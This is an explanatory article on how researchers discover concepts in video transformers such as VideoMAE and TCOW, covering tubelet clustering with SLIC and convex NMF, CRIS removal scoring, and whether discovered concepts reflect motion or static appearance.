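# Concept discovery in video transformers: how researchers find the concepts these models use, and whether the concepts concern motion or appearance

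## Video transformers, concepts, and the difference between motion and appearance

A video transformer is a neural network that divides a clip into small blocks of space and time and relates the blocks through an operation called attention. Engineers train these networks to name actions, follow objects or fill in missing parts of a video. Training sets the numbers inside the network but doesn't show what they represent. Concept discovery methods break the network's internal activity into parts a person can recognise, such as a hand, a tracked object or something falling, without a predefined list of parts.

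Researchers first developed concept discovery methods for still images. Video adds a problem because some of the concepts should concern motion, and motion always comes with other changes. For example, a cup that slides to the right also appears in a new place in every frame. A network could respond to the sliding or only to the separate places, and on many clips both would lead to the same answer. Much of the research on these models tries to determine which of the two a network responds to.

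### From a clip to tokens

The Base version of the network introduced in *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022), for example, takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The network groups the frames in pairs, which gives 8 time steps, and cuts each pair into blocks that are 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. Each time step has 14 blocks across and 14 down, or 196 in total, so the clip has 8 × 196 = 1,568 blocks.

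Each block, or tubelet, contains 2 × 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 1,536 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. (In this literature, "tubelet" can also mean a larger connected region of a video that spans several frames.) The network also adds a code for the block's place and time to each token. Without this code, attention would treat the clip as an unordered set of patches.

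Each VideoMAE token covers two frames, so it can contain some information about movement before attention combines information across tokens. Some other video transformers make each token from a single frame, so they can only get information about movement through attention.

### Attention, heads, layers and the residual stream

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in VideoMAE Base. In each layer, attention comes first. The layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much of the other token's value flows across. With $i$ for the receiving token, $j$ for any token it can draw on, and $D_h$ for the length of the query, the rule is

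$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the clip of the sliding cup, the token over the cup at time step 5 can use information from the token where the cup was at time step 4, which is how a single token could encode the cup's displacement.

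Every layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel. These copies, called attention heads, each have their own learned matrices and can specialise. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) found one head in a tracking model that highlights falling objects and another in the same layer that marks only position (*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*).

The layer then adds the heads' combined output to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. A small network applied to each token separately (an MLP) makes a second addition. If we leave out a rescaling step,

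$$z' = z + W_O\,[s^{1}; \dots; s^{A}], \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(z'),$$

where $A$ is the number of heads and $W_O$ a learned matrix. The running sum that each token carries from layer to layer is the residual stream. Heads read from it, process what they read, and write their results back.

Researchers can stop the network after any layer and examine its activations, the 1,568 vectors. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) point out in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* that the vector at a given place by then depends on the entire clip. A token over the cup may hold the cup's speed or just its colour and place, and the token's location in the frame doesn't determine which.

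### The models and the datasets

Six models come up again and again, and they differ mainly in their training task and in how they combine frames.

Tong and colleagues train VideoMAE without labels by hiding about 90% of a video's blocks and having the network rebuild the missing pixels. They hide the same squares at every time step, because otherwise the network could often copy a missing patch from a neighbouring frame. V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) also learns from hidden blocks, but instead of pixels it predicts the vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes for the hidden parts. The reasoning is that a network can predict an object's path but not the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and training it to rebuild pixels would make it try to predict the leaves too. V-JEPA 2's training data include more than a million hours of video.

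In both of these models, every token can draw on every other. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which uses single-frame patches and splits attention into two steps. A token first draws on tokens at the same place in other frames, then on tokens in its own frame. For 8 frames of 196 patches each, this takes 206 comparisons per patch instead of 1,569.

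In *InternVideo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained one network on masked video and another to match videos with text, then combined them into a model of the same name. In *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues (2023) adapted TimeSformer into a tracker called TCOW, which they trained on simulated videos. Given an object marked in the first frame, TCOW outlines that object in every frame, even when it is hidden, and also outlines whatever hides it and whatever contains it.

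DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is an image model trained on a large curated collection of unlabeled images. When applied to video, it processes each frame separately, so nothing inside it can depend on motion. Li and colleagues therefore use it as a control.

Two datasets supply most of the real footage. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Kinetics-400, which has 306,245 YouTube clips of about ten seconds each in 400 classes of human action. Telling some classes apart, such as different swimming strokes, requires information about change over time. Others can be recognized largely from an object in the frame, such as the trombone in "playing trombone".

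Something-Something was a reaction to labels of that second kind. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) first wrote caption templates like "Dropping [something] into [something]", then asked crowd workers to film them with objects they chose. They worried that networks would "cheat" by reading the object from one frame or guessing the action from the hand's position, so they grouped near-identical actions, including pretended ones, and encouraged workers to film a whole group with the same object. The first release had 108,499 clips. The second, Something-Something v2 or SSv2, has 220,847 clips in 174 classes.

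Bertasius and colleagues trained a TimeSformer in which each token could attend only to tokens in its own frame. It reached 76.9% accuracy on Kinetics-400, against 78.0% for the version with attention across time, but only 36.6% on SSv2, against 59.5%. A high score on Kinetics is therefore very weak evidence that a model uses motion. The 36.6% on SSv2 is still far above random guessing, which would give under 1% with 174 classes, so the precautions taken in SSv2 reduced the static clues without removing them.

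### What one frame can and cannot settle

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes static from dynamic information by the number of frames each requires. A single frame can supply static information, such as colour, texture, shape or position. Dynamic information, which other papers call temporal, comes only from several frames together and includes speed and direction of motion.

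They preferred "static" and "dynamic" to the more familiar "appearance" and "motion". "Dynamic" is broader than "motion" because it includes changes without movement, such as a light flashing on and off in one spot. "Static" is narrower than "appearance". An insect on matching bark may be invisible in every frame and show its outline only when it walks. That outline is part of the insect's appearance, but it isn't static because no single frame contains it.

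Goyal and colleagues included "Moving [something] from left to right" and "Moving [something] from right to left" among the ten "easy" classes they chose for their early experiments. A frame from the middle of such a clip, with a hand on a cup at the centre of a table, shows the cup's colour, shape and position but fits both labels equally well. A left-to-right clip played backwards looks much like a right-to-left clip, so two clips with opposite labels can contain nearly the same frames in opposite order. A method that averages over the frames loses the order it needs to tell them apart. Mirroring a clip also swaps the labels. Tong and colleagues randomly flipped Kinetics clips during training but did not flip SSv2 clips.

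Frames from the ends of a clip help more, since a cup that starts at the far left will probably go right. *Chirality in Action* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) tested this by collecting 16 groups of temporally opposite actions from SSv2, such as folding and unfolding, and training a linear classifier on DINOv2 features of the frames. One frame from either end gave decent accuracy, but far below that of the full set of frames, so telling these actions apart does require more than a snapshot. Accuracy rose with the number of frames and levelled off at about 16, and keeping the frames in order worked better than averaging them.

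However, they do not require a model to represent motion internally. Bagad and Zisserman joined DINOv2's frame descriptions in order, and the result generally matched or beat much heavier video models, including VideoMAE. The comparison somewhat favors DINOv2, because by default they averaged the tokens of video transformers that lack a dedicated summary token, and averaging blurs order. Even so, the classifier needed only a series of static descriptions. "Cup on the left" early and "cup on the right" late are enough to answer "left to right", even if no feature in the network represents rightward motion. Li and colleagues call this entanglement of motion with changes in appearance the coupling problem.

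### Features, concepts and heatmaps

Li and colleagues use "feature" to mean a single direction in the space of a model's activations. For a token with vector $r$ and a direction $w$, the feature's activation is the dot product $w \cdot r$, which is large when the token points strongly in that direction. The direction may be one of the 768 coordinate axes or any mixture of them, and it need not stand for anything a person could name. A feature is static if a single frame could determine its value, and temporal if that takes several frames.

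A concept is a pattern in a model's internal activity that recurs across many videos and that a person can recognise when shown examples. In VTCD, the discovery method of Kowal, Dave and colleagues, a concept is a cluster of space-time regions that the model represents with similar vectors. A person names the concept by looking at examples from the cluster, so if the regions all cover hands, it is called a hand concept. The name can be wrong. For example, a viewer might call a cluster "moving right" when it actually groups objects near the right edge of the frame, most of which happened to arrive from the left.

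Researchers can instead start with a list of named concepts, collect labelled examples of each, and check whether the model's activity reflects them. This gives clear answers about the listed concepts but none about any others. Kowal and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, object that nobody knows which concepts to list for video, and that labelling videos densely would be hard even with a list.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, avoid most of the manual labelling but keep fixed types of concept. Their system, DANCE, inserts a layer of named concepts between a trained video network and a new classifier, so that every prediction passes through them. The motion concepts are clusters of human pose sequences, which leave out clothing and background. For the object and scene concepts, they asked a language model what usually appears with each action.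 The resulting explanations are easy to read and separate motion from context by design, but they explain the new classifier. The original network may organise its activity quite differently, and unsupervised discovery tries to find out how.

Lee and colleagues built DANCE because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, which colour the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Their example is a clip of a baseball swing. If the colour falls on the batter's upper body, the model may have used the twist of the torso or merely the jersey. If it spreads to the grass, the model may have relied on the field. They make the same complaint about VTCD, which also shows its concepts as highlighted regions, and the complaint is fair if the highlights are considered alone. A highlight that follows a cup across a table shows where the activity is, but it would look the same whether the feature responds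 to cups in general or only to cups moving right.

### Kinds of evidence

Li and colleagues separate evidence about a whole model from evidence about one layer's representation and evidence about a single feature. The TimeSformer experiment provides evidence about the whole model. Attention across time raises accuracy on SSv2, but the scores don't show what information the tokens carry. Several other kinds of experiment provide more direct evidence, each suited to a different question.

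- Does the model need this concept? Researchers remove it and measure the loss in performance. A large loss shows that the concept matters, whether it is static or dynamic.
- Is the concept peculiar to one network? Comparing layers and independently trained models shows where a concept appears and how widely.
- Does the name fit? Human labels and user studies can test whether a concept covers what its discoverers think it covers.
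- Does the activity follow the look of a clip or its changes over time? Shuffling the frames keeps each image intact and destroys the order. Repainting a clip in another style keeps the movement and alters colour and texture.
- Can speed or direction be read out of a given layer? A linear probe, a simple model trained on the activations, answers this, although it may work the answer out from a series of positions.
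- Is this particular feature static? Synthetic clips of one ball on a plain background give the experimenter control over everything that changes, which makes a strict test possible. The price is a scene far simpler than a hand moving a cup across a table.

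## Grouping a model's features into space-time concepts

Most of these experiments need a set of concepts to start from. To find one, researchers commonly cut images or videos into regions, describe each region by the network's activations, and group regions with similar descriptions into concepts. This method comes from work on still images, where researchers divide up the pixels, but VTCD divides up the network's features instead.

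### Two image methods

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method that explains one class of an image classifier at a time. For each class, they took 50 images and segmented every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. They resized each segment to the network's usual input size and ran it through the network by itself.

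The researchers then grouped the segments by their activations using k-means clustering, which starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. They discarded segments far from their cluster's centre and treated the rest of each cluster as a concept. In a test with 30 people, participants picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time when the other five came from one ACE concept, about as often as with hand-labelled concepts (97%).

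The most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. Static clues like this let a video model do well on Kinetics without using motion.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, objected to several parts of ACE. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, the user has to choose a layer in advance, and the blank filling around a lone segment may distort the activations. Their method takes random rectangular crops, which need no filling, and replaces k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). If $A$ holds the activations with one row per crop, NMF looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

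$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U V^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each column of $V$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop showing both a saw blade and a tree trunk can have a large weight on each. Concepts can only add up, not cancel each other out, which tends to make them easy to interpret.

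If a concept is still hard to understand, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the largest weights on it and factorise their activations from an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have combined the simpler concepts that make it up. They also show what a concept can add to a heatmap, using a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network classified as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

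### Supervoxels, the first video version

*Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended ACE to video as 3D ACE. A 3D ConvNet is an older kind of video network that slides small filters across a clip's width, height and duration, without using tokens or attention. Ji, Wang and Kato (2023) developed the method in more detail under the same title.

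The researchers start with 200 training videos from one class and divide each video three times, into 15, 50 and 80 supervoxels. A supervoxel is a connected blob of pixels that extends through several frames, such as a swinging arm. When two supervoxels in a video overlap heavily, the researchers keep only one. They fill the rest of each frame with an average image value, run each supervoxel through the network, and sort all the supervoxels of the class into 25 clusters. They then keep the 40 supervoxels nearest the centre of each cluster.

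To score a concept, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of its supervoxels from those of random videos. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_c$, is the concept activation vector. For a video $x$ with activations $f(x)$, and with $p_y$ for the network's score for class $y$, the influence of the concept and its overall importance are

$$I_c(x) = \nabla p_y\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_c, \qquad S_c = \frac{\#\{x : I_c(x) > 0\}}{K},$$

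where $K$ is the number of videos in the class. $I_c$ is positive if a small push in the direction of the concept would raise the class score, and $S_c$ is the share of videos for which this is true. In the class "bending back", the two top concepts scored 0.94 and 0.89 and covered body parts and the bending action. The two lowest scored about 0.25 and lay mostly in the background.

Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to learn which objects or motions matter for a class, but a high score does not always show whether the classifier used appearance or motion. For example, a supervoxel that follows a bending torso contains both the torso and the bend, and the random videos may have neither. The classifier can then separate the two groups by the torso's appearance alone.

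The settings also affect the resulting concepts. On low-resolution clips of people walking, jogging and boxing, the standard settings produced many background segments. With coarser segmentation and 15 clusters, the concepts were easier to recognise.

### Why VTCD cuts features instead of pixels

Scale was one of two problems that led Kowal and colleagues to abandon pixel segments when they developed VTCD. A single frame of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels and a clip of 16 frames has about 800,000, and the number of ways to divide them into regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. 3D ACE keeps this manageable by making only 145 supervoxels per video, but 200 videos still require up to 29,000 separate runs through the network for one class. Its developers, Ji and colleagues, call the method time-consuming for large datasets.

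The other problem is that colour boundaries may not match anything the model encodes. A white cup on a white tablecloth may share a segment with the cloth even if the network represents the two very differently. The problem is harder with the tracker TCOW, which has to follow objects that are out of sight. When a ball is inside a pot, the pixels show only the pot, so no segmentation of the pixels can outline the ball, although the tokens over the pot may still carry information about the ball.

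VTCD therefore runs each whole video through the network once and then cuts up the activations. The network never has to process an isolated fragment on a grey background. In removal experiments, Kowal and colleagues found that the resulting concepts were more faithful to the model than concepts from random crops.

### From keys to tubelets

Kowal and colleagues use 30 randomly sampled videos and analyse every attention head in every layer separately. They take the key vectors from each head because *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), a study of image transformers, suggested that keys give the most meaningful clusters.

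VideoMAE Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the procedure runs 144 times. In each head, a linear projection reduces the token's 768 numbers to a key of 64 numbers. If the projection leaves out some of the token's information, VTCD cannot find it in that head.

For one head and one video, the keys form a grid of 8 time steps by 14 rows by 14 columns. VTCD divides this grid into tubelets with an algorithm called SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). In the documentation of scikit-image, the Python library whose default settings VTCD mostly keeps, SLIC is just k-means on colour and position together. VTCD puts the key in place of the colour and adds time to the position. In its standard form, the distance that SLIC uses to assign token $p$ to centre $q$ is

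$$D^2(p,q) = \lVert z_p - z_q \rVert^2 + m^2\, \frac{\lVert u_p - u_q \rVert^2}{S^2},$$

where $z$ is the key, $u$ the place in the space-time grid and $S$ the typical spacing between centres. Kowal and colleagues ask for 12 segments. With 1,568 tokens, this gives about 131 tokens per tubelet and a spacing of roughly five tokens.

The number $m$ is the compactness. If it is close to zero, tokens join mainly because their keys are similar, and a tubelet can follow a cup across the table. If it is large, tokens join mainly because they are near each other, and the tubelets become regular blocks. The cup then passes from one block into the next, and each of these blocks contains parts of both the cup and the table.

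SLIC also requires every tubelet to be connected and absorbs stray fragments, so the final number may differ from 12. Kowal and colleagues prefer connected tubelets because a viewer has to watch only one region at a time. But SLIC may split the path of a fast object into pieces. For example, if a small cup jumps several tokens between one time step and the next, its patches do not touch.

VTCD then averages the keys inside each tubelet. If $R_j$ is the set of tokens in tubelet $j$,

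$$t_j = \frac{1}{|R_j|} \sum_{p \in R_j} z_p .$$

With about 12 tubelets in each of 30 videos, one head produces some 360 such averages.

Averaging the keys removes information about motion that exists only in the order of the tokens, but it can preserve motion information that the network has already encoded in each token. Suppose one coordinate of the key records only how far right a cup is. A cup that moves through positions 1, 2 and 3 has the same average, 2, as a cup that moves through 3, 2 and 1. Now suppose another coordinate is +1 whenever the cup moves right and −1 whenever it moves left. The averages are then +1 and −1, so clustering can separate the two clips.

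### Clustering tubelets across videos

The next step groups tubelets from different videos. Let $T$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $M$ tubelets and one column for each of the $d$ coordinates of the key. Ordinary NMF would approximate $T$ by a product of two matrices without negative entries, and such a product cannot reproduce negative activations.

Kowal and colleagues trace the negative values to GeLU, which transformers use in place of ReLU. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, whereas GeLU lets small negative values through. The explanation for keys is simpler, since they come from a linear projection, which can produce values of either sign.

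Adding a constant to every entry until none was negative made the clusters worse when Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) tried it in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. On one benchmark, the share of points in the right cluster fell from 57% to 53%.

Their alternative, convex NMF, accepts data of either sign. It requires every concept to be a weighted average of actual data points, and only the weights have to be non-negative. With tubelets as rows, the problem is

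$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; G \ge 0}\ \lVert T - G\,W^\top T \rVert_F^2, \qquad H = W^\top T .$$

For $Q$ concepts, $W$ and $G$ both have $M$ rows and $Q$ columns. Each column of $W$ gives each tubelet's share in one concept, and the shares add up to one. The rows of $H$ are the resulting centroids, which can have negative coordinates because $T$ does. Each row of $G$ shows how much of each concept one tubelet contains. K-means is the special case in which every tubelet belongs to exactly one concept and all members of a concept have equal shares.

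Ding and colleagues store data points as columns and write $X \approx X W G^\top$. The formula above is the same equation transposed. Kowal and colleagues store tubelets as rows but keep the order of the column version. Their printed objective, with $P$ for the matrix that they call $G$, is

$$\min_{C > 0,\; P > 0}\ \lVert T - T P C \rVert^2,$$

where $P$ has $d$ rows and $Q$ columns. The shapes do multiply, but $TP$ mixes the coordinates of each tubelet when it should mix tubelets. The condition $C > 0$ would also rule out centroids with negative coordinates, which were the reason for leaving ordinary NMF. In addition, the paper makes each row of $P$ add up to one, where a weighted average needs the columns to do so.

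The printed equation probably contains a slip in notation. The paper's text describes clusters of tubelets, and the project page, *VTCD* (2024), describes the cluster centres as the concepts. Implementing the equation literally would produce a different method.

To solve the problem, Ding and colleagues begin with a k-means result, add 0.2 to each entry of the membership matrix so that no weight starts at zero, and then improve $G$ and $W$ in turn. Let $K = TT^\top$ be the table of inner products between tubelets, and let $K^+$ and $K^-$ hold the sizes of its positive and negative entries. The update for $G$ is

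$$G_{jq} \leftarrow G_{jq} \sqrt{\frac{[K^+ W + G W^\top K^- W]_{jq}}{[K^- W + G W^\top K^+ W]_{jq}}},$$

and the one for $W$ has a similar form. The factor under the root is never negative, so the weights stay non-negative. Ding and colleagues proved that the error never rises from one update to the next, but the process can stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

Convex NMF matched the known classes better than k-means did on all seven datasets tested, which consisted of documents, system logs and measurements. A variant that leaves the centroids unrestricted was slightly more accurate than convex NMF, so convex NMF gives up some accuracy for centroids that are easier to interpret. None of the datasets contained neural network activations.

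### Six tubelets and two concepts

Suppose a head has only two coordinates and the videos give six tubelets. The first three lie over cups and the other three over hands. K-means separates the two groups, and equal shares of one third give the centroids

$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(2,-1)+(3,-1)+(4,-1)\big] = (3,-1),$$
$$h_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(-1,2)+(-1,3)+(-1,4)\big] = (-1,3).$$

With these centroids fixed, the best non-negative weights are as follows.

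| Tubelet | Average key | Weight on concept 1 | Weight on concept 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cup) | (2, −1) | 0.7 | 0 | (2.1, −0.7) |
| 2 (cup) | (3, −1) | 1 | 0 | (3, −1) |
| 3 (cup) | (4, −1) | 1.375 | 0.125 | (4, −1) |
| 4 (hand) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.7 | (−0.7, 2.1) |
| 5 (hand) | (−1, 3) | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) |
| 6 (hand) | (−1, 4) | 0.125 | 1.375 | (−1, 4) |

The squared errors add up to 0.2. If each tubelet were replaced by its centroid, as in k-means, the total would be 4. With ordinary NMF, the total would be at least 6, because the data contain −1 six times and the closest value NMF can produce is 0.

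The printed VTCD objective reaches an error of zero here if $P$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every entry must be strictly positive, the error can still get as close to zero as one likes. With the identity matrices, the "concepts" are the coordinate axes, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the "weights" are the original keys, including their negative values, so the solution does not group the cups together.

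Convex NMF can also improve on 0.2 if $W$ is free to change. With the centroids at tubelets 1 and 4, non-negative weights reproduce all six tubelets exactly. So a concept's centroid, though always an average of tubelets, may sit at the edge of the group. This is unusually easy with two centroids in two dimensions. With seven five-dimensional points, Ding and colleagues got centroids very close to those of k-means.

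### How many concepts

The number of concepts $Q$ is not known in advance. VTCD chooses it with the silhouette score, which compares a tubelet's average distance $a$ from the other members of its cluster with its average distance $b$ from the members of the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

A value near 1 means the tubelet fits its own cluster much better than any other, and a negative value means it is closer to a neighbouring cluster.

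Kowal and colleagues combine this score with the elbow method and a threshold of 0.9. The elbow method keeps adding clusters until another one brings little improvement. They don't explain whether 0.9 applies to the score itself or to the ratio between one score and the next. The six tubelets above average only about 0.76 even though they form two clear groups, so 0.9 would be a very demanding target for the score itself. A ratio also fits the elbow method better.

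After a viewer names the clusters, VTCD ranks them with CRIS, which removes many random sets of clusters and measures how much the model's performance drops.

### Limits of the procedure

Kowal and colleagues had to tune the compactness separately for each model on held-out data. They settled on 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both versions of VideoMAE and 0.15 for InternVideo. The values have no absolute meaning because distance between keys and distance in the grid have different units. The compactness also partly determines what the highlights look like. A high value produces blocks that stay in one place, and a viewer could mistake their shape for something the model computed. If blocks from the same place in many videos end up in one cluster, that is evidence about the keys, but the outline of the blocks may come from SLIC.

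The method has difficulty with concepts that have no definite place, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge. A camera pan or a dimming light changes the whole frame. SLIC still cuts the clip into about a dozen compact tubelets, and the signal of the pan is present in all of them, so it doesn't help distinguish one from another. Clustering across videos could in principle group all the tubelets from panning clips, but the differences between hands, cups and tables compete with the pan's signal.

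The tubelets also don't overlap, so if a head encodes both the cup and its rightward movement at the same tokens, the two are averaged together. The weights in $G$ allow a tubelet to contain several concepts, which partly addresses Fel and colleagues' criticism of ACE, but they cannot give those concepts different outlines. Small objects may similarly be averaged with their surroundings. A ball that covers one token at each of eight time steps takes up only eight tokens, while the average tubelet has about 131.

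Thirty videos are a small sample. If an object falls in three of them, a "falling object" concept may depend on a few tubelets, and anything else those clips share could shape the cluster. Kowal and colleagues don't report whether another 30 videos would give the same concepts.

*Concepts in Motion* (2025) introduces MoTIF, a more recent system that finds concepts with a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, instead of by clustering keys. A classifier predicts from these concepts and applies attention over time to each one separately, so a user can check when a concept supported the prediction. Letting the concepts influence one another recovers some accuracy on demanding datasets but makes their contributions harder to separate. Like DANCE, MoTIF explains a classifier built around concepts, so it doesn't solve the problems VTCD has in explaining existing models.

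The main difficulty in judging whether a concept concerns motion is that VTCD itself links the regions through time. If someone applied it to the image model DINOv2, the tokens over a sliding cup would be similar in neighbouring frames, and SLIC could join them into one tubelet. The highlight would then follow the cup across the table, although no token contained any information from another frame.

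Clustering doesn't separate motion from appearance either. Tubelets over falling objects may end up together because the keys encode falling, or because the objects are all in mid-air with no hand touching them, which is visible in a single frame. VTCD doesn't test whether its concepts are static in the sense of Li and colleagues. A test would need objects that look the same and are in the same places but are not falling, and 30 randomly chosen videos may not include any.

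## Removing concepts to see which ones the model needs

A cluster of tubelets can be easy to name and still make no difference to the model's output. To find out which clusters matter, researchers hide a cluster's tokens from the rest of the model and measure how much worse the model performs.

Kowal and colleagues run a video through the network up to the layer $l$ where they found the concept, set the activations in the concept's tubelets to zero, and let the remaining layers finish the computation:

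$$\hat y = f_{[l,L]}\big(Z_l \odot (1 - B_c)\big).$$

$Z_l$ is the layer's activations, and $f_{[l,L]}$ is the rest of the network. The mask $B_c$ is 1 at the concept's tokens and 0 elsewhere, so the product keeps everything except the concept.

Removing one concept at a time works well in convolutional networks but has little effect in transformers, whose attention heads partly duplicate one another. Suppose two heads both carry information about a falling cup. Removing the concept from either head alone doesn't change accuracy, because the other head still passes the information to later layers. Both concepts then get a score of zero, although the model needs at least one of them.

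### Removing many concepts at once

Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS) avoids this by removing many concepts together. Each trial picks a random set of concepts from all layers and heads, hides all of them, and records the loss in performance. The score of concept $c_i$ adds up the losses from the trials that hid it:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mathbb{D}(\tilde y, y) - \mathbb{D}(\hat y_k, y)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \in C^k].$$

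There are $K$ trials, and $C^k$ is the set of concepts hidden in trial $k$. The last factor is 1 if that set contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. $\mathbb{D}$ measures how well a prediction matches the correct answer $y$, first for the normal prediction $\tilde y$ and then for the prediction $\hat y_k$ made with the concepts hidden. Kowal and colleagues ran 4,000 trials for each model except TCOW, for which they ran 8,000 because its scores took longer to settle.

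Each trial has to hide a large share of the concepts. If five heads duplicate one another and each trial hides a random half of all concepts, only about 3% of trials hide all five. If each trial hides 90%, about 59% of trials hide all five. But if the share is too large, the model fails in almost every trial and the scores no longer distinguish the concepts.

For example, a model might have three concepts, A, B and C, and fail only when both A and B are removed. Removing any one concept leaves the model working, so single removal gives all three a score of 0. Across all eight possible sets of removed concepts, the model fails for two, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and B each belong to both sets, so they score 2/8 = 0.25. C is irrelevant but belongs to one of the sets, so it scores 1/8 = 0.125.

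CRIS puts the concepts in the right order, but its scores don't measure their absolute importance. C contributes nothing, yet it scores half as high as A because of the trial that hid it along with A and B.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods based on removal, including RISE, the image method that inspired CRIS. It points out that RISE averages results only over sets that include a given feature. CRIS has a similar limitation because it uses only the trials that hid the concept. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting, compares results with and without the feature. In the example, it is the average loss with the concept hidden minus the average loss with it visible.

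| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CRIS, all eight sets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Even a good score for each part can understate a group's combined effect. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) used a similar method to score the 384 attention heads of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They ran 3,000 trials, each removing a random quarter of the heads, and scored each head by the average loss over the trials that removed it. Removing the top-scoring quarter lowered accuracy on ten SSv2 actions by 34.3 percentage points. Removing the quarter that attends over the shortest spatial distances lowered it by 43.6 points, although the two groups have limited overlap.

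Yang and colleagues attribute this to how short steps combine. A local head passes information only to nearby tokens, but over many layers the information can travel across the whole frame. Removing a random quarter of the heads probably leaves most of these routes intact, which would explain why the individual scores are too low.

### Attribution curves

To test a ranking of concepts by importance, researchers remove the concepts in order and plot performance against the share removed, which gives an attribution curve. If the ranking is good, performance drops quickly when the most important concepts go first, and the area under the curve is small. When the least important go first, performance should stay high for longer and the area should be large.

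Kowal and colleagues compared VTCD with a baseline that uses random crops of the video and scores each crop by removing it alone. With the most important concepts removed first, the area was 0.174 for the baseline and 0.102 for VTCD in TCOW, and 0.240 and 0.094 in VideoMAE. Ranking the random crops with CRIS instead gave areas of 0.166 in TCOW and 0.157 in VideoMAE. So nearly all of the improvement in TCOW came from the tubelets, while more than half of the improvement in VideoMAE came from CRIS.

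In the reverse order, CRIS alone raised the area for VideoMAE from 0.300 to 0.607, and adding the tubelets raised it only slightly more, to 0.625. For TCOW, the area hardly changed, rising from 0.274 to 0.288.

A gradient score takes less compute than CRIS because it estimates a concept's importance from how steeply the output changes as the activations change, without thousands of trials. In a test averaged over ten randomly chosen SSv2 classes, it did about as well as CRIS for TCOW but much worse for VideoMAE. CRIS clearly beat both a random order and single removal on both models.

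However, CRIS has an advantage in this comparison because its ranking and the curves both come from setting groups of concepts to zero and measuring the damage. The curves show that CRIS predicts the effect of further removals, which removing concepts one at a time fails to do in transformers. They can't show whether removal accurately reflects how the intact network works.

### Weaker results for supervoxels

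3D ACE ranks concepts using gradients, so removing concepts is a more independent test of the ranking. Ji and colleagues divided each test video into supervoxels, assigned each one to the nearest concept, and blanked out one concept after another. They also started from a blank video and added concepts one by one. They ran both tests on three 3D ConvNets with ten Kinetics classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the highest-scoring concepts, random concepts and the lowest-scoring concepts, in that order.

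| Network | All concepts present | Five removed | One added | Five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 79.6 | 43.5 / 45.0 / 47.7 | 22.3 / 21.9 / 23.3 | 58.5 / 55.8 / 52.3 |
| R3D | 75.6 | 24.4 / 28.1 / 28.1 | 11.7 / 10.6 / 9.8 | 46.7 / 41.3 / 41.5 |
| I3D | 85.6 | 41.9 / 44.0 / 46.3 | 23.3 / 25.8 / 25.4 | 61.9 / 56.7 / 55.8 |

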